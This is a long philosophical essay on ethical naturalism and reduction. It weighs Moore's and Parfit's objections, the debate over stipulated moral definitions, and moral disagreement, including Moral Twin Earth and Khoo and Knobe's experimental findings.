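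The naturalist can escape by adding a description to the word's meaning, for instance that rightness is a feature of actions. Howard and Laskowski think this creates a new difficulty. Suppose the basic principle of morality is that we ought to maximise happiness. Anyone who understands this principle knows that today's being Monday is no part of what makes it true, just as it is no part of what makes seven prime. Howard and Laskowski explain this with Kit Fine's distinction between two kinds of necessary truth. "Socrates exists or he does not" is true however things turn out, because each way things could turn out makes one half of it true. How things turn out plays no part in making "Socrates is identical to himself" true. Howard and Laskowski place basic moral principles in the second group. Natural facts are usually thought to be located in space and time, and Howard and Laskowski conclude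 that it is part of the meaning of basic moral principles that no such facts make them true.

The dilemma works for yellow roses, but Bedke (2020) shows in *What Normativity Cannot Be* that the rest of it does not count against the naturalist's main claim. Things are luminous if and only if they radiate light, and this too is true however things turn out, yet being luminous simply *is* radiating light. Similarly, a principle linking wrongness to unhappiness could be independent of every particular natural fact even if wrongness were the property of failing to maximise happiness. Bedke adds that a naturalist might start from particular cases. She could say that an executioner's act is wrong because of its natural features, and that the general principle is true because it summarises many such cases.

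Bedke's own repair starts from what normative thoughts are like. When we think of something as a reason, it appears to have authority over what we do. He suggests that this appearance might reveal the nature of the property itself, as some philosophers think that feeling pain reveals what pain is. If normative concepts do reveal the nature of the properties they are about, and we can describe that nature only in normative terms, then no natural property could be a normative one, since we can describe the nature of a natural property without normative terms.

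Bedke doubts that normative concepts do reveal this, with good reason. Feeling pain may well reveal what pain is, since pain is a state of the person who feels it. But wrongness is supposed to be a property of acts such as spearing a captive, so it is less clear that thinking about it would reveal its nature. Elizabeth Anscombe noticed the same sense of authority in the emphatic "ought", which she said had "mesmeric force", and took it for a relic of an older way of thinking that no longer made sense. Bedke still thinks that naturalists have not properly explained why normative thoughts seem this way. They have mostly offered metaphors in which our feelings gild or stain the world. His argument gives the normativity objection the premise it lacked. But that premise is close to what Bengson and colleagues mean by non-naturalism, that some properties are normative by nature, so it will persuade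 few people who were not already inclined to accept the conclusion.

### The triviality objection

Parfit's other argument resembles the older complaint about barren tautologies, but it concerns properties and not definitions. It therefore applies even to naturalists who say that "wrong" and their chosen natural phrase differ in meaning. We can set it out using an example of Copp's, in which wrong acts are those that undermine the general welfare:

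1. Suppose that being wrong is the same property as undermining the general welfare.
2. "Acts that undermine the general welfare are wrong" gives us substantive information about how to act only if it tells us that these acts have some further, normative property.
3. If being wrong and undermining the general welfare are the same property, there is no further property for the claim to tell us about.
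4. So the claim tells us only that acts that undermine the general welfare undermine the general welfare.
5. But the claim does give us substantive information, if it is true, and naturalists put it forward because they think that it does.
6. So being wrong is not the same property as undermining the general welfare.

One reply is that the same reasoning would make chemistry trivial. It was a discovery that water is H2O, even though this does not give water a property over and above being H2O. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, addresses this when replying to Julia Markovits, who holds that a fact counts in favour of an act just when it shows how the act would fulfil a desire the person would have after informed deliberation.

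His example is heat. We first knew heat through its effects, as whatever melts solids and causes certain sensations. Scientists then discovered that the property with those effects is having molecules that move energetically. That was informative because having such molecules is different from having those effects. Similarly, the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine, but being bright is not the same as making the Moon shine. A naturalist who follows the heat example exactly should say that undermining the general welfare is the property that *makes* acts wrong. This would be informative, but only because being wrong is now different from undermining the general welfare, so the claim no longer reduces wrongness to that property.

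The naturalist could instead pick out wrongness by a role described without moral words. It would be a real discovery that our blame responds to the property of undermining the general welfare. But an arena organiser who learned this would have learned something about blame, and could still ask whether our blame responds to the right thing. If the role is that of *deserving* blame, the naturalist has to reduce desert as well. So Parfit is right that the comparison with heat does not settle the matter. The reduction could still be true, since a claim can be informative in other ways.

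### How naturalists reply

Copp's account of how an identity can be informative distinguishes facts as states of the world from facts as true propositions. "Water is water" and "water is H2O" are different propositions that report the same state of the world. Similarly, "this act will undermine the general welfare" and "this act will be wrong" might report the same state of the world. Someone could still believe that torture undermines the general welfare without believing that it is wrong, and if we lacked the concept of wrongness, we could not adopt a policy of avoiding wrongdoing. On this account, the claim in step 2 is false, because learning that a concept we use to guide our conduct applies to an act can be substantive even if the act has no further property.

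Parfit welcomed this reply as the end of his main disagreement with Copp. He had meant to attack only naturalists who deny that there are any non-natural normative facts, and he took Copp to accept such facts, understood as true propositions. By then, Parfit was a relaxed realist about such truths. He even allowed that "wrong" and "undermines the general welfare" could refer to the same property in one sense, because the two necessarily apply to the same acts. In that sense, being the only even prime number is the same property as being the positive square root of 4. In a finer sense, which distinguishes properties largely by how they are described, the properties in each pair differ.

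This concession shows that the objection depends heavily on how finely we count properties. If different descriptions always pick out different properties, wrongness is certainly not the same property as undermining the general welfare, but naturalists never meant to deny that. If two descriptions can pick out one property, the identity might hold and could still inform someone who knew the property under only one description. A robust realist such as Enoch thinks that wrongness is an additional feature of the world, and would not regard the reconciliation between Parfit and Copp as a victory for his side.

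Dowell and Sobel, writing in the same volume as Copp, also deny that Parfit has shown that naturalists cannot state informative identities. They argue that his objection does not rule out some forms of naturalism that don't depend on definitions, and that his own position is therefore significantly less well supported than he thought.

Tanyi (2006), in *Naturalism and Triviality*, accepts that Parfit has identified a real difficulty. He imagines Joe, who wants to climb Mount Everest. Joe notes that climbing it would satisfy his desire, adds that having a reason to do something just is a matter of its satisfying a desire, and concludes that he has a reason to climb. He seems to have got nowhere, since he ends with the same fact he started with. Tanyi thinks that when people reason about what to do, they take themselves to reach a new conclusion, and that a naturalist has to explain how.

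He thinks the best explanation is Railton's distinction between reductions that vindicate a thing and reductions that eliminate it. When chemists found that water is H2O and salt is sodium chloride, they did not conclude that water and salt don't exist. The reductions explained why both exist and behave as they do. Similar attempts to explain phlogiston and vital force led scientists to conclude that neither exists. Railton's example closest to ethics is seaworthiness, which consists only of the physical features that keep a ship safe at sea. A shipwright who learns what those features are has learned something useful and has no reason to stop calling ships seaworthy.

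Railton sets two conditions for a reduction to vindicate an idea. It must preserve the idea's main functions, and it must show why we should deliberate and act in accordance with the property it identifies. Seaworthiness easily meets the second condition, because people who go to sea want to come back. Wrongness may not meet it, since the arena organisers do not want what the visitor wants. Tanyi concludes that Parfit's objection seriously threatens such reductions but does not refute them, and that we have to examine each proposed reduction separately.

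### Which reductions are in trouble

The modest form of Moore's argument counts against definitions of the word "wrong", but more strongly against some than others. It comes close to refuting the definition "what our community disapproves of", because moral reformers regularly say that their community disapproves of something that is not wrong. It is weaker against definitions in terms of idealised values, but a definition that avoids the argument by building a moral standard into the ideal conditions no longer defines "wrong" in non-moral terms.

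Moore's argument has no force by itself against identities that make no claim about meaning, and the normativity objection has little unless normative concepts are transparent. The triviality objection is stronger because it shows that Railton and the philosopher who identifies wrongness with causing needless suffering can't defend their identities just by comparing them to the identity of water and H2O. They also have to explain how someone who learns such an identity learns something about what to do.

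Neither Moore nor Parfit has an argument here against naturalists such as Sturgeon, who think wrongness is natural but irreducible. Tanyi argues against them that if the natural features of the killing are enough to make "the killing is wrong" true, an additional moral property is redundant. But this objection is about what exists, not what a definition leaves out, and it applies at least as strongly to the additional property that non-naturalists propose.

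These arguments also do not show that wrongness is independent of what people value. They apply equally to the view that wrongness is violating our values and to the view that it is inflicting needless suffering, which does not make wrongness depend on anyone's endorsement. And someone who thinks that wrongness depends entirely on values can avoid them by saying that violating our values *makes* an act wrong, but that being wrong is a further property. Parfit recommended a similar move to Markovits, whose theory is about reasons. He objected to the revised view on different grounds, that it would still imply that what agony is like gives us no reason to want to avoid it, and he thought that nobody could have a good argument for that.

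## The charge that reduction turns ethics into a game of definitions

Moore's argument does not count against someone who simply announces what she will mean by "wrong". Suppose the visitor to the arena says she means "causing needless suffering". The games cause a great deal of it, so they are wrong in her sense. An organiser says he means "dishonouring our ancestors". The games honour them, so they are not wrong in his sense. Both have spoken the truth, but their exchange has done nothing to stop the games.

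Critics who accuse reductionists of turning ethics into a game of definitions have exchanges like this one in mind. The accusation does not fit Boyd, who thinks that investigation reveals what "good" refers to. It also differs from Parfit's triviality objection. Parfit asked whether an identity between wrongness and a natural property could be informative, while these critics worry that speakers get to choose the property. Some writers do think the sensible way to proceed is to state a definition and then consult the facts, and they have a better case than the exchange in the arena suggests.

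### Say what you mean, and the facts will answer

*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (Muehlhauser, 2011), an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if "sound" means an auditory experience. Once two people notice that they have been using the word in these two ways, they have nothing left to argue about. Some definitions fail, however, because nothing in the forest fits them, as when someone uses "sound" to mean fairies that carry messages through the air.

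Muehlhauser treats moral words in the same way. He imagines the neuroscientist Sam Harris asking whether religious totalitarianism is better than the welfare states of Northern Europe, where "better" means tending to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. Evidence can answer that question, and it favours the welfare states. Muehlhauser also imagines the theologian Bill Craig asking whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, where "ought" means "approved of by an essentially just and loving God". Muehlhauser thinks there is no such God, so Craig's question, like a question about fairies, is about something that doesn't exist. He calls someone who answers moral questions this way an austere metaethicist. Someone might protest that a thing could maximise well-being and still not be good. The austere metaethicist answers that he has already said what he means by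 "good", and adds, "I'm not here to debate definitions; I'm here to get something done."

Whether morality is objective also depends on how the terms are defined. If the Nazis had won the war and persuaded everybody that torturing Jews was moral, the torture would still not have raised the average well-being of conscious creatures, so wrongness in Harris's sense does not depend on opinion. But Muehlhauser points out that some kinds of objectivity are easy to get by definition. If "objective" means only "independent of *human* opinion", a moral code defined by the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee, is also objective.

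Singer, in *The Triviality Of The Debate Over "Is-Ought" And The Definition Of "Moral"* (1973), argues that it makes no practical difference which definition of "moral" people adopt. He compares two extreme definitions. Neutralists say that a person's moral principles are whichever principles she allows to override all the others, even if one of them is "Clasp your hands three times every hour". Descriptivists say that a principle is moral only if it has a certain form and content, for example if it concerns everyone's suffering and happiness, impartially assessed.

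Jack wants Bill to give money to famine relief instead of spending it on a Mercedes. If they are descriptivists, Jack can prove from the facts about suffering that Bill morally ought to give, but Bill can reply that in that case he is not interested in morality. If they are neutralists, Bill cannot dismiss his moral principles, because they are by definition the ones he acts on when he is rational. But he can say that his principles take account only of his own suffering and that of his family and friends. Either way, Jack has to turn to the same appeals: to Bill's sympathy, to the satisfaction of having made the world a little better, or to the kinds of friendship that selfish people miss. Both definitions leave a gap between the facts and what Bill does, and they differ only in whether it comes before or after the moral judgment.

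The British philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a definition that seems to combine the advantages of both. He held that a moral principle is one that a person acts on and is prepared to prescribe for everyone, whatever position she might be in. Jack can then ask Bill how he would like it if other people bought luxuries while he starved. Singer replies that an egoist who refuses to prescribe his principles for everyone has no moral principles in Hare's sense, and Jack must use the same appeals as before to persuade him to acquire some. If Bill is devoted to the ideal of self-reliance, he may also be willing to starve for it. Singer concludes that no definition of morality can close the gap, and that moral philosophers should say how they are using the word and move on.

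This is a good argument about the word "moral", but Singer thinks it is the philosophers who are quarrelling over a word, not Jack and Bill. He thinks the important issue is how facts are connected with reasons for acting, and leaves it open whether Bill has a reason to help people he cares nothing about. Much later he came to think Bill does. He told the interviewer Joseph Walker, in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, that there are objective moral truths and that we all have reasons to reduce the suffering of complete strangers. He could believe this and still think it makes no difference which reasons we call moral.

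Hare doubted that anything remained to discuss. In *Nothing Matters*, Hare (1972) tells of a cheerful young Swiss man staying with Hare's family who, after reading Camus and concluding that nothing matters, shut himself in his room and hardly ate. Hare asked him what people use the word "matters" for, and they agreed that it expresses concern, which is always somebody's. Since the young man was concerned about plenty of things, he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered, and the next morning he ate a hearty breakfast.

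Hare dealt with the objectivity of values in a similar way. An objectivist says that he has a moral intuition that an act is wrong, and a subjectivist says that he has an attitude of disapproval. Hare thought that these were two names for the familiar experience of thinking something wrong. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds in which people care about exactly the same things, one with objective values built into its fabric and the other with those values annihilated. The difference between the two worlds, he said, is "none whatever." On this view, when the visitor tells the crowd that the killing is *objectively* wrong, the word "objectively" adds only emphasis.

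Hare was not a reductionist, since he denied that moral judgements state facts. But if he is right about the two worlds, reductionists cannot be leaving out objective value, because there is nothing to leave out.

### What the critics object to

One complaint is that reduction lets anyone win a moral argument by stipulating what "wrong" means. Muehlhauser rules out definitions that refer to nothing, like Craig's, but "dishonouring our ancestors" and "annoying Washoe" both refer to something. A speaker could therefore make any act permissible by choosing a suitable definition.

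Wei Dai, who argued with Muehlhauser about these ideas in 2011, pointed out that people readily accept that "sound" has two senses but do not treat rival moral definitions the same way. If an egoist says that it is right to murder Bob, and explains that by "right" he means "serving my interests", nobody replies that in that case it's true. Wei Dai thought that a moral disagreement was more like the one between chemists who disagreed about the nature of fire, some believing that it was the release of phlogiston and others that it was oxidation. If one of them had announced that by "fire" he meant the release of phlogiston, he would have made the discussion more confused. The comparison explains why stipulating a definition seems like cheating. But the chemists could point to the same flame, and it is much less obvious what the visitor and the organisers can both point to.

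Critics also complain that reduction leaves unanswered the question people most want to ask. A woman in the crowd knows that the games cause needless suffering and that they honour the ancestors. She accepts that the killing is wrong under one definition but not the other, and wonders which standard she should use. If she asks an austere metaethicist, he will ask what she means by "should". She can say that she means what reduces suffering, or what honours the ancestors, but choosing between those was her problem.

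Will Sawin pressed this point in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011). Muehlhauser had said that he loses interest in a claim about what people ought to do if it is not about the world as it is. Sawin replied that Muehlhauser, like everyone else, spends much of his time working out what to do. Muehlhauser makes observations, thinks about them and reaches a decision, and he could put each step into words. The last step would be something like "I ought to do this", and he surely does not lose interest in that claim.

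An austere metaethicist could answer that only a decision remains at that step. Patrick Nowell-Smith took a similar view, treating "What shall I do?" as the fundamental question of ethics. No adviser can answer that question, because the person asking it is making up her mind. Parfit objects in *Normativity* that "What *should* I do?" is a different question, and that advisers might know the answer. Someone trapped in a burning building may conclude that he should jump, because he will die otherwise, and still have to decide to jump. Before he reached that conclusion, he was trying to find something out. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay written against the prevailing opinion on that forum, similarly observes that people who are unsure whether eating meat is wrong take themselves to be discovering the answer rather than inventing it.

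As with Enoch's argument from deliberation, people's belief that they are discovering something does not prove that there is anything to discover. But the complaint requires only that the woman's question make sense. If it does, offering her a choice of definitions does not answer it.

Finally, critics complain that reduction treats disagreements about what is important as disagreements about a word. Hare told objectivists that they and the subjectivists were saying the same thing in different words. Parfit answers that Hare misinterprets objectivists. When they say that an act really is wrong, they are talking about what they believe, that the act is wrong, and not describing the experience of thinking it wrong. Subjectivists deny that this belief is true in the sense objectivists intend.

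Parfit answers the two-worlds argument with an analogy to arithmetic. Suppose someone believes that 5 + 3 = 8 because people who add three to five nearly always get eight. We object that the sum does not depend on what people do and could not have been otherwise. He asks us to imagine a world exactly like ours except that its arithmetical truths are not necessary. He says that people there would do their sums just as we do, so our talk of necessity adds nothing. This is a poor argument. If 5 + 3 = 8 is a necessary truth, it is necessary everywhere, so there is no such world to imagine.

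The badness of suffering may be like this. If objectivists are right, intense suffering is bad in every possible world. If Hare is right, it makes no sense to say that suffering has the property of being bad, so it has that property in no world. Either way, one of Hare's two worlds is impossible, which is why nobody can describe the difference between them. Parfit's point is that the two views still differ over whether badness is found in every world or in none.

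Parfit does not claim that this shows which view is true, or even that anybody could explain objective badness to someone who finds the idea empty. He admits that we can explain normative concepts only by using other normative concepts, and thinks the same is true of the concepts of time and necessity. Someone who sympathises with Hare may reply that they have a use for clocks and arithmetic but have never needed objective badness. So Parfit has removed an argument against the idea without giving the sceptic much reason to adopt it.

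Mackie also disagreed with Hare, although he thought there were no objective values. In his 1977 book, he compared Hare's argument to the claim that it makes no difference whether there are material objects or only minds and their experiences, because people could have the same experiences either way. Hardly anyone now accepts that argument. Mackie also noticed that Hare considered only people who already have their concerns, and not how they might acquire new ones. If there were objective values, an organiser could come to care about the captives by finding something out, as he might find out that the arena's foundations are cracked. If there are none, he can come to care only by developing a new feeling. This gives the question some content that a sceptic can understand. But it works only if objective values can influence what people believe, and many realists find it difficult to explain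 how they could.

### How reductionists can reply

Muehlhauser agrees with much of the complaint about stipulation. He warns against assuming that a definition someone has stipulated for "ought" matches what that person already meant by it, and suspects that it never does. The purpose of a definition is to let two people move on to a question they can answer. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union adopted a new definition of "planet", which Muehlhauser thinks is more useful than the ordinary idea, but it changed nothing in the sky. Similarly, the organiser does not settle his dispute with the visitor by defining "wrong" as "dishonouring our ancestors". He has only told her that the games honour the ancestors, which she never denied.

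This answers the worry that anyone can win by stipulating a definition. It also partly answers the complaint about disagreement, because two people who stop using the word "wrong" can see what they still disagree about. They may find that they disagree about a fact, such as how much the captives suffer. The visitor and the organisers agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether to stop the games, so the word was not the problem. An austere metaethicist can consistently say this and add that they want different things, but he cannot say that either side is mistaken in wanting what it wants.

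The replacement words may also be contentious. A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's essay objected that "well-being" was nearly as disputed as "moral", and that defining "moral" in terms of "well-being" only hid the ethical question inside the idea of a good life. The same reader noted that courts rely on terms such as "good cause" and "unconscionable contract", and doubted that anyone could replace them with a physical description that people would still understand. Muehlhauser replied that he had no room to unpack every term. But for someone deciding how to live, unpacking them is the difficult part. Harris would have to say whether the crowd's delight counts towards well-being, and an organiser would not accept a definition that excluded it.

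Stipulating a definition does not help someone who wants to know which standard she should use, and Muehlhauser does not claim that it does. In his essay, a character named Alex asks how she can do what is right if she is not sure what she means by "right". The austere metaethicist refuses to answer. Muehlhauser contrasts him with an empathic metaethicist, who would help Alex work out which processes in her mind produced the question and then answer the question she was trying to ask. He describes this as a future project that would need a much more complete science of the brain.

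The project makes sense only if Alex already means something definite that she cannot put into words. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed that she does. On his view, when people call something right, they are applying a standard far too complicated to state in a phrase such as "maximise pleasure". They did not choose this standard, and they cannot discover its structure by looking inward. Yudkowsky uses this to explain Moore's open question. A competent speaker will feel that any simple formula a philosopher offers leaves something out, and she will be correct. Jackson also thought that the right definition was hidden from speakers, but he expected to find it by systematising platitudes they accept. On Yudkowsky's view, much of the standard may never have appeared in any platitude.

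The standard is also fixed as the one the speaker's word refers to now, whatever she may come to value later. If someone drugged the visitor's water and she came to love the games, she would start using "right" for a different standard, but the games would still be wrong by the one she means today. This resembles the rigidified version of Lewis's theory, with a complicated standard in place of our actual dispositions.

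An example from Wei Dai helps separate such a standard from a speaker's opinion of it. A man too tired to think asks a friend what he should order for dinner. The friend considers what he knows about the man's tastes and tells him to have the fish. He means that the fish is the best choice, not that his own reasoning favours it. If he meant only that his reasoning favoured it, his statement would be true even if he had made a mistake. Similarly, someone who calculates the hundredth digit of pi and states it is making a claim about pi, not about her calculation. Wei Dai later doubted that the example showed what "should" *means*, since a hearer can infer things from a sentence that are not part of its meaning. If Alice tells Bob that he should wear his rain boots, he can infer that there are puddles, but she has not said so.

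If Yudkowsky is right, nobody can win an argument by announcing a definition, because speakers can be wrong about what their own words refer to. The woman's question also has an answer on his view, because "should" already refers to the standard she is struggling to apply. She can discover that answer by thinking harder, imagining the captives' last hours more vividly, or noticing which of her convictions she would give up first. The experience of discovery that *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* offers as evidence for realism would be accurate, but she would be discovering what follows from a standard she already has.

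She might also ask whether she should follow this standard rather than another. On Yudkowsky's view, she can answer only by applying the standard again. He could reply that she has nothing else to judge with, and that people who rely on explanations are in the same position, as Enoch pointed out. A realist will say that she wanted to know whether the standard is any good, and that the fact that it is hers doesn't show that it is.

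The complaint about disagreement returns in a more serious form. Two people from the visitor's home may well share a standard and disagree about what it implies, as two students may disagree about a long sum. But the organisers' values permit the games even after reflection, so their word "wrong" seems to name a different standard. If so, the visitor is correct that the games violate one standard, and the organisers are correct that the games satisfy another. The outcome is the same as in the exchange about suffering and ancestors, although nobody chose a definition this time.

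David Lewis thought the argument over whether there really are values was partly about words, and he saw nothing shameful in that. In his paper for the symposium with Smith and Johnston, he concluded that the things with the best claim to the name "value" do not quite deserve it. How to respond to this, he wrote, "is mainly a matter of temperament". A philosopher can loudly announce that there are no values, say that there are values but people have been terribly wrong about them, or call the question empty and let everyone say what they please. Lewis preferred to say calmly that value, like simultaneity, is not quite what some of us thought. Physicists still called events simultaneous after relativity showed that observers in relative motion can disagree about which ones are.

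Joyce, in *Metaethical pluralism* (2012), develops Lewis's thought into a position called metaethical ambivalence. Joyce's enlightened naturalist knows that her way of making the idea of morality precise is optional. She does not think that the sceptic is failing to see plain facts, and she can adopt his view when she wants to see what a world without values is like. An enlightened sceptic knows that his scepticism also depends on a permissible but optional clarification, and he can adopt the naturalist's view too. This is a considerable concession, because in *The Myth of Morality* Joyce had treated the commitment to categorical reasons as one that moral language could not give up.

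Lewis and Joyce therefore accept the complaint about disagreement in one kind of case. Railton thinks that injustice is wrong even if a knave has no reason to avoid it. An error theorist may agree with him about the injustice and the knave's reasons, and conclude that nothing is wrong. If they also agree about everything else in the world, they disagree only about how much a thing can lack and still deserve the name "wrongness", which doesn't discredit either of them.

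Enoch and Parfit think the organisers have a reason to stop the games whatever they care about, while Railton and Joyce think the organisers may have none. A calm temperament will not settle which of them is right. Nor will it help the woman in the crowd decide whether to get up and leave. She learns from Lewis only that something comes fairly close to deserving the name of what she is asking about.

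## Whether people with different values disagree about what is wrong

The visitor says that the games are wrong and an organiser says that they are not, so they seem to contradict each other. But simple subjectivists think that people who call an act wrong mean that it violates their own values. If they are right, the visitor has said that the games violate the visitor's values, and the organiser has said that they do not violate the organiser's. Both claims are true, so the two speakers disagree no more than someone who says "I live in Cambridge" and someone else who says "I live in Somerville", an example from the Boston Review essay. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement.

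Moore raised the problem in 1912 as an objection to subjectivism. A. J. Ayer, a British philosopher who defended an early form of expressivism in the 1930s, accepted the consequence, conceding that "one really never does dispute about questions of value" (quoted in Plunkett and Sundell 2013, *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*). He thought that people who seem to be arguing about values are really arguing about facts. The visitor and the organisers agree about all the facts, so on Ayer's view they have nothing to argue about.

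Basing wrongness on shared values only partly solves the problem. If "wrong" refers to the values of the speaker's community, two organisers can contradict each other about whether a new kind of combat is wrong, but neither can contradict a visitor whose community has different values. Michael Smith's theory avoids the problem only if all fully rational people would agree on what to value.

Some other words change what they refer to from speaker to speaker. *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion* (Björkholm 2025) gives some examples. If you say "I am tired" and I say "I am not tired", nobody thinks we disagree. If you say that Jim is tall and I say that he isn't, we may seem to disagree until I learn that you meant tall for a twelve-year-old. *Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* includes the sentence "January is a winter month". A Norwegian and an Australian who argued about that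 sentence could settle the matter by saying where they live. But the visitor and the organiser can explain their values to each other in full detail and will still disagree about whether the games are wrong, which suggests that "wrong" does not work like "tall".

The realist's simple explanation of the disagreement is that both people are talking about the same property and one of them is mistaken about whether the games have it. But the disagreement is not conclusive evidence that they mean the same property. Björkholm points out that people also go on arguing about what counts as a person, or as knowledge, after finding out that they use the words differently.

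### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons showed in 1991 that a realist view can also imply that people with different values don't disagree about what is wrong. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is not H2O. Putnam thought that the word "water" there refers to the other liquid. If a traveller from Earth points at a lake there and says "That isn't water", she does not contradict a local who says that it is, and once they both know the chemistry, they have nothing left to argue about.

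On Moral Twin Earth, people use the word "wrong" much as we do, to criticise one another and decide what to do, but a different natural property governs their use of it. Suppose that on Earth the governing property is the one a consequentialist theory describes, so people tend to call an act wrong when some alternative would have had better results. On Moral Twin Earth it is the one a duty-based theory describes, so people tend to call an act wrong when it breaks a duty, even if breaking it does more good. An Earthling says that it is not wrong to lie to a dying man to spare him distress, and a Twin Earthling says that it is.

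On Boyd's theory, a word refers to whatever regulates its use over time. If different properties regulate two speakers' use of "wrong", the speakers are referring to different properties, and both can be right when one calls an act wrong and the other denies it. But most people who consider such a case feel that the speakers disagree, and that learning what regulates each other's use of the word would not end the argument. Horgan and Timmons concluded that "wrong" does not get its reference the way "water" does.

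Neither property in the story depends on anyone's attitudes, so stance-independence does not avoid the problem. A naturalist who says that wrongness is a real, discoverable property must also explain why everyone who uses the word is talking about that property. Boyd faces the same problem as the subjectivist unless human needs have governed the arena society's moral words as well as ours. Non-naturalists face a similar puzzle about a rival to "ought" that guides action just as ours does but applies to different acts.

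Some naturalists deny that their view has any special difficulty explaining moral disagreement. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow note that critics usually trace the supposed difficulty to the naturalist's account of how words get their meaning. The two defend analytic naturalism, the view that moral claims mean the same as certain complicated claims about natural facts, and argue that it can make sense of moral disagreements between communities.

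Dowell doubts that our reactions to Moral Twin Earth are evidence at all. My feeling that the Pope is not a bachelor is evidence about what "bachelor" means because I speak English, and my grasp of the word shapes the feeling. But nobody speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth. Philosophers invented it and stipulated what governs its words, so our feeling that its "wrong" means the same as ours is a guess about a foreign language.

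Translators make such guesses all the time, though. In 1952 Hare imagined a missionary on an island whose people use one of their words to praise whoever collects the most scalps. Hare thought that the missionary should translate the word as "good", because the islanders use it to commend people, and that the missionary and the islanders disagree about who is good. Such a guess is weaker evidence than a competent speaker's judgement, as Dowell says, but it is some evidence. Perhaps, however, we feel only that the missionary and the islanders are in conflict, and infer from this that their words mean the same. That inference is open to question, and two philosophers have tested whether ordinary speakers make it.

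### Whether people hear a contradiction

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, asked people about a man, Dylan, who buys an expensive knife and tests it by stabbing a passer-by. One speaker says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim overhears this and says that Dylan did do something morally wrong. Depending on the version, the first speaker comes from Jim's own culture, a tribe in the Amazon, or another planet. Each participant read one version and answered one question on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

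Some participants rated the claim that at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect. In the first experiment, with 248 people, the others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject what the first speaker said by saying "No". In the second, with 521 people, the others rated whether the two speakers disagree. The average ratings were:

| First speaker | One must be incorrect (experiment 1) | "No" is appropriate (experiment 1) | One must be incorrect (experiment 2) | They disagree (experiment 2) |
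|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Jim's culture | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| From an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

People were less inclined to say that somebody must be incorrect when the speaker was more foreign, but they still said that the two disagreed. The gap between answers to the two questions was statistically significant only for the extraterrestrial in the first experiment, but in all three cases in the larger second experiment.

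A third experiment, with 299 people, compared the stabbing with a dispute about whether Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. In both cases the first speaker was an extraterrestrial. In the moral case, people gave an average rating of 3.7 to the claim that one speaker must be incorrect and 5.1 to the claim that "No" was appropriate. For Napoleon the averages were 5.2 and 5.6, too close to count as a difference. Khoo and Knobe conclude that people hear some moral disputes as disagreements in which both sides may be right. Finlay (2017) says relativists can now use such evidence to argue that the burden of explanation is on their opponents, who think that people on opposite sides of a moral dispute always contradict each other.

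This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Answers varied widely, so an average near the middle of the scale suggests that participants were divided, not that they agreed both speakers could be right. The Napoleon dispute shows how noisy the question was, since one of those speakers plainly must be wrong, yet the average was only 5.2. The organisers are human, like the Amazonian speaker, for whom the average stayed above the midpoint. Participants may also have assumed that an extraterrestrial means something different by "morally wrong", which would tell us little about what two humans mean by it.

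Even on that last reading, the participants recognised a disagreement between speakers they took to mean different things by their words. This is enough for defenders of value-based accounts, provided they can explain what the disagreement consists in.

### Disagreeing without contradicting

People often disagree without contradicting each other. In one of Khoo and Knobe's examples, Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer". Neither has asserted anything, so neither has said anything false. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson thought that moral disputes were largely like this, and called them disagreements in attitude rather than in belief. On this view, the visitor is against the games, the organiser is for them, and each is trying to change the other's mind, even if their beliefs don't conflict.

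It is hard to say when two attitudes conflict. One suggestion is that they conflict if nobody could rationally hold both at once. Björkholm reports a counterexample by Teresa Marques. One person cannot sensibly intend both to stop smoking and to have a cigarette, but if you intend to stop and I intend to have a cigarette, we do not disagree. Another suggestion is that attitudes conflict if they cannot both be satisfied. This fits the visitor, who wants the games to end, and the organiser, who wants them to continue. But two spectators who each want the last seat in the arena cannot both get it, and they need not disagree about anything. The visitor can also disagree with a Roman who died two thousand years ago, although neither can now frustrate what the other wants. Gibbard's appeal to plans for situations we will never face handles this case better.

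Plunkett and Sundell think the disagreement is about how to use words. Suppose two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste a pot of chili. Oscar says it's spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and each speaks truly by their own standard for "spicy". But cooks stop adding spice once everyone calls the dish spicy, so it matters to both of them which standard the kitchen adopts. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people dispute how to use a word by using it. They think many serious disputes are of this kind. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department's 2002 definition required pain at the level of death, organ failure or the permanent loss of a significant body function. Two people who follow these different definitions can both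 speak truly when one says that waterboarding is torture and the other denies it, but it matters a great deal which definition a government uses.

On this account, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling disagree about which concept should guide how people live and what they hold one another responsible for. Plunkett and Sundell think they would disagree about this even if they never met. Similarly, the visitor is pressing the arena society to apply "wrong" to the games, because people generally avoid and punish what they call wrong. The account also explains why arguing over definitions can matter. When the visitor and the organiser each announced what they meant by "wrong", they stopped arguing about what everyone else should mean by it, which was the one thing their words might have affected.

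Björkholm raises two objections. One, which she borrows from Herman Cappelen, is that the account gets the topic wrong, because the visitor is talking about killing captives, not about a word. Plunkett and Sundell would answer that ordinary speakers cannot be expected to notice such a fine distinction, and that people can argue about a word because they care about something else. The other objection is more serious. If the visitor is claiming that people *should* use "wrong" in her way, we have to ask what "should" means. If it means "should, according to my values", then she and the organiser can both be right about that too, and again they do not disagree.

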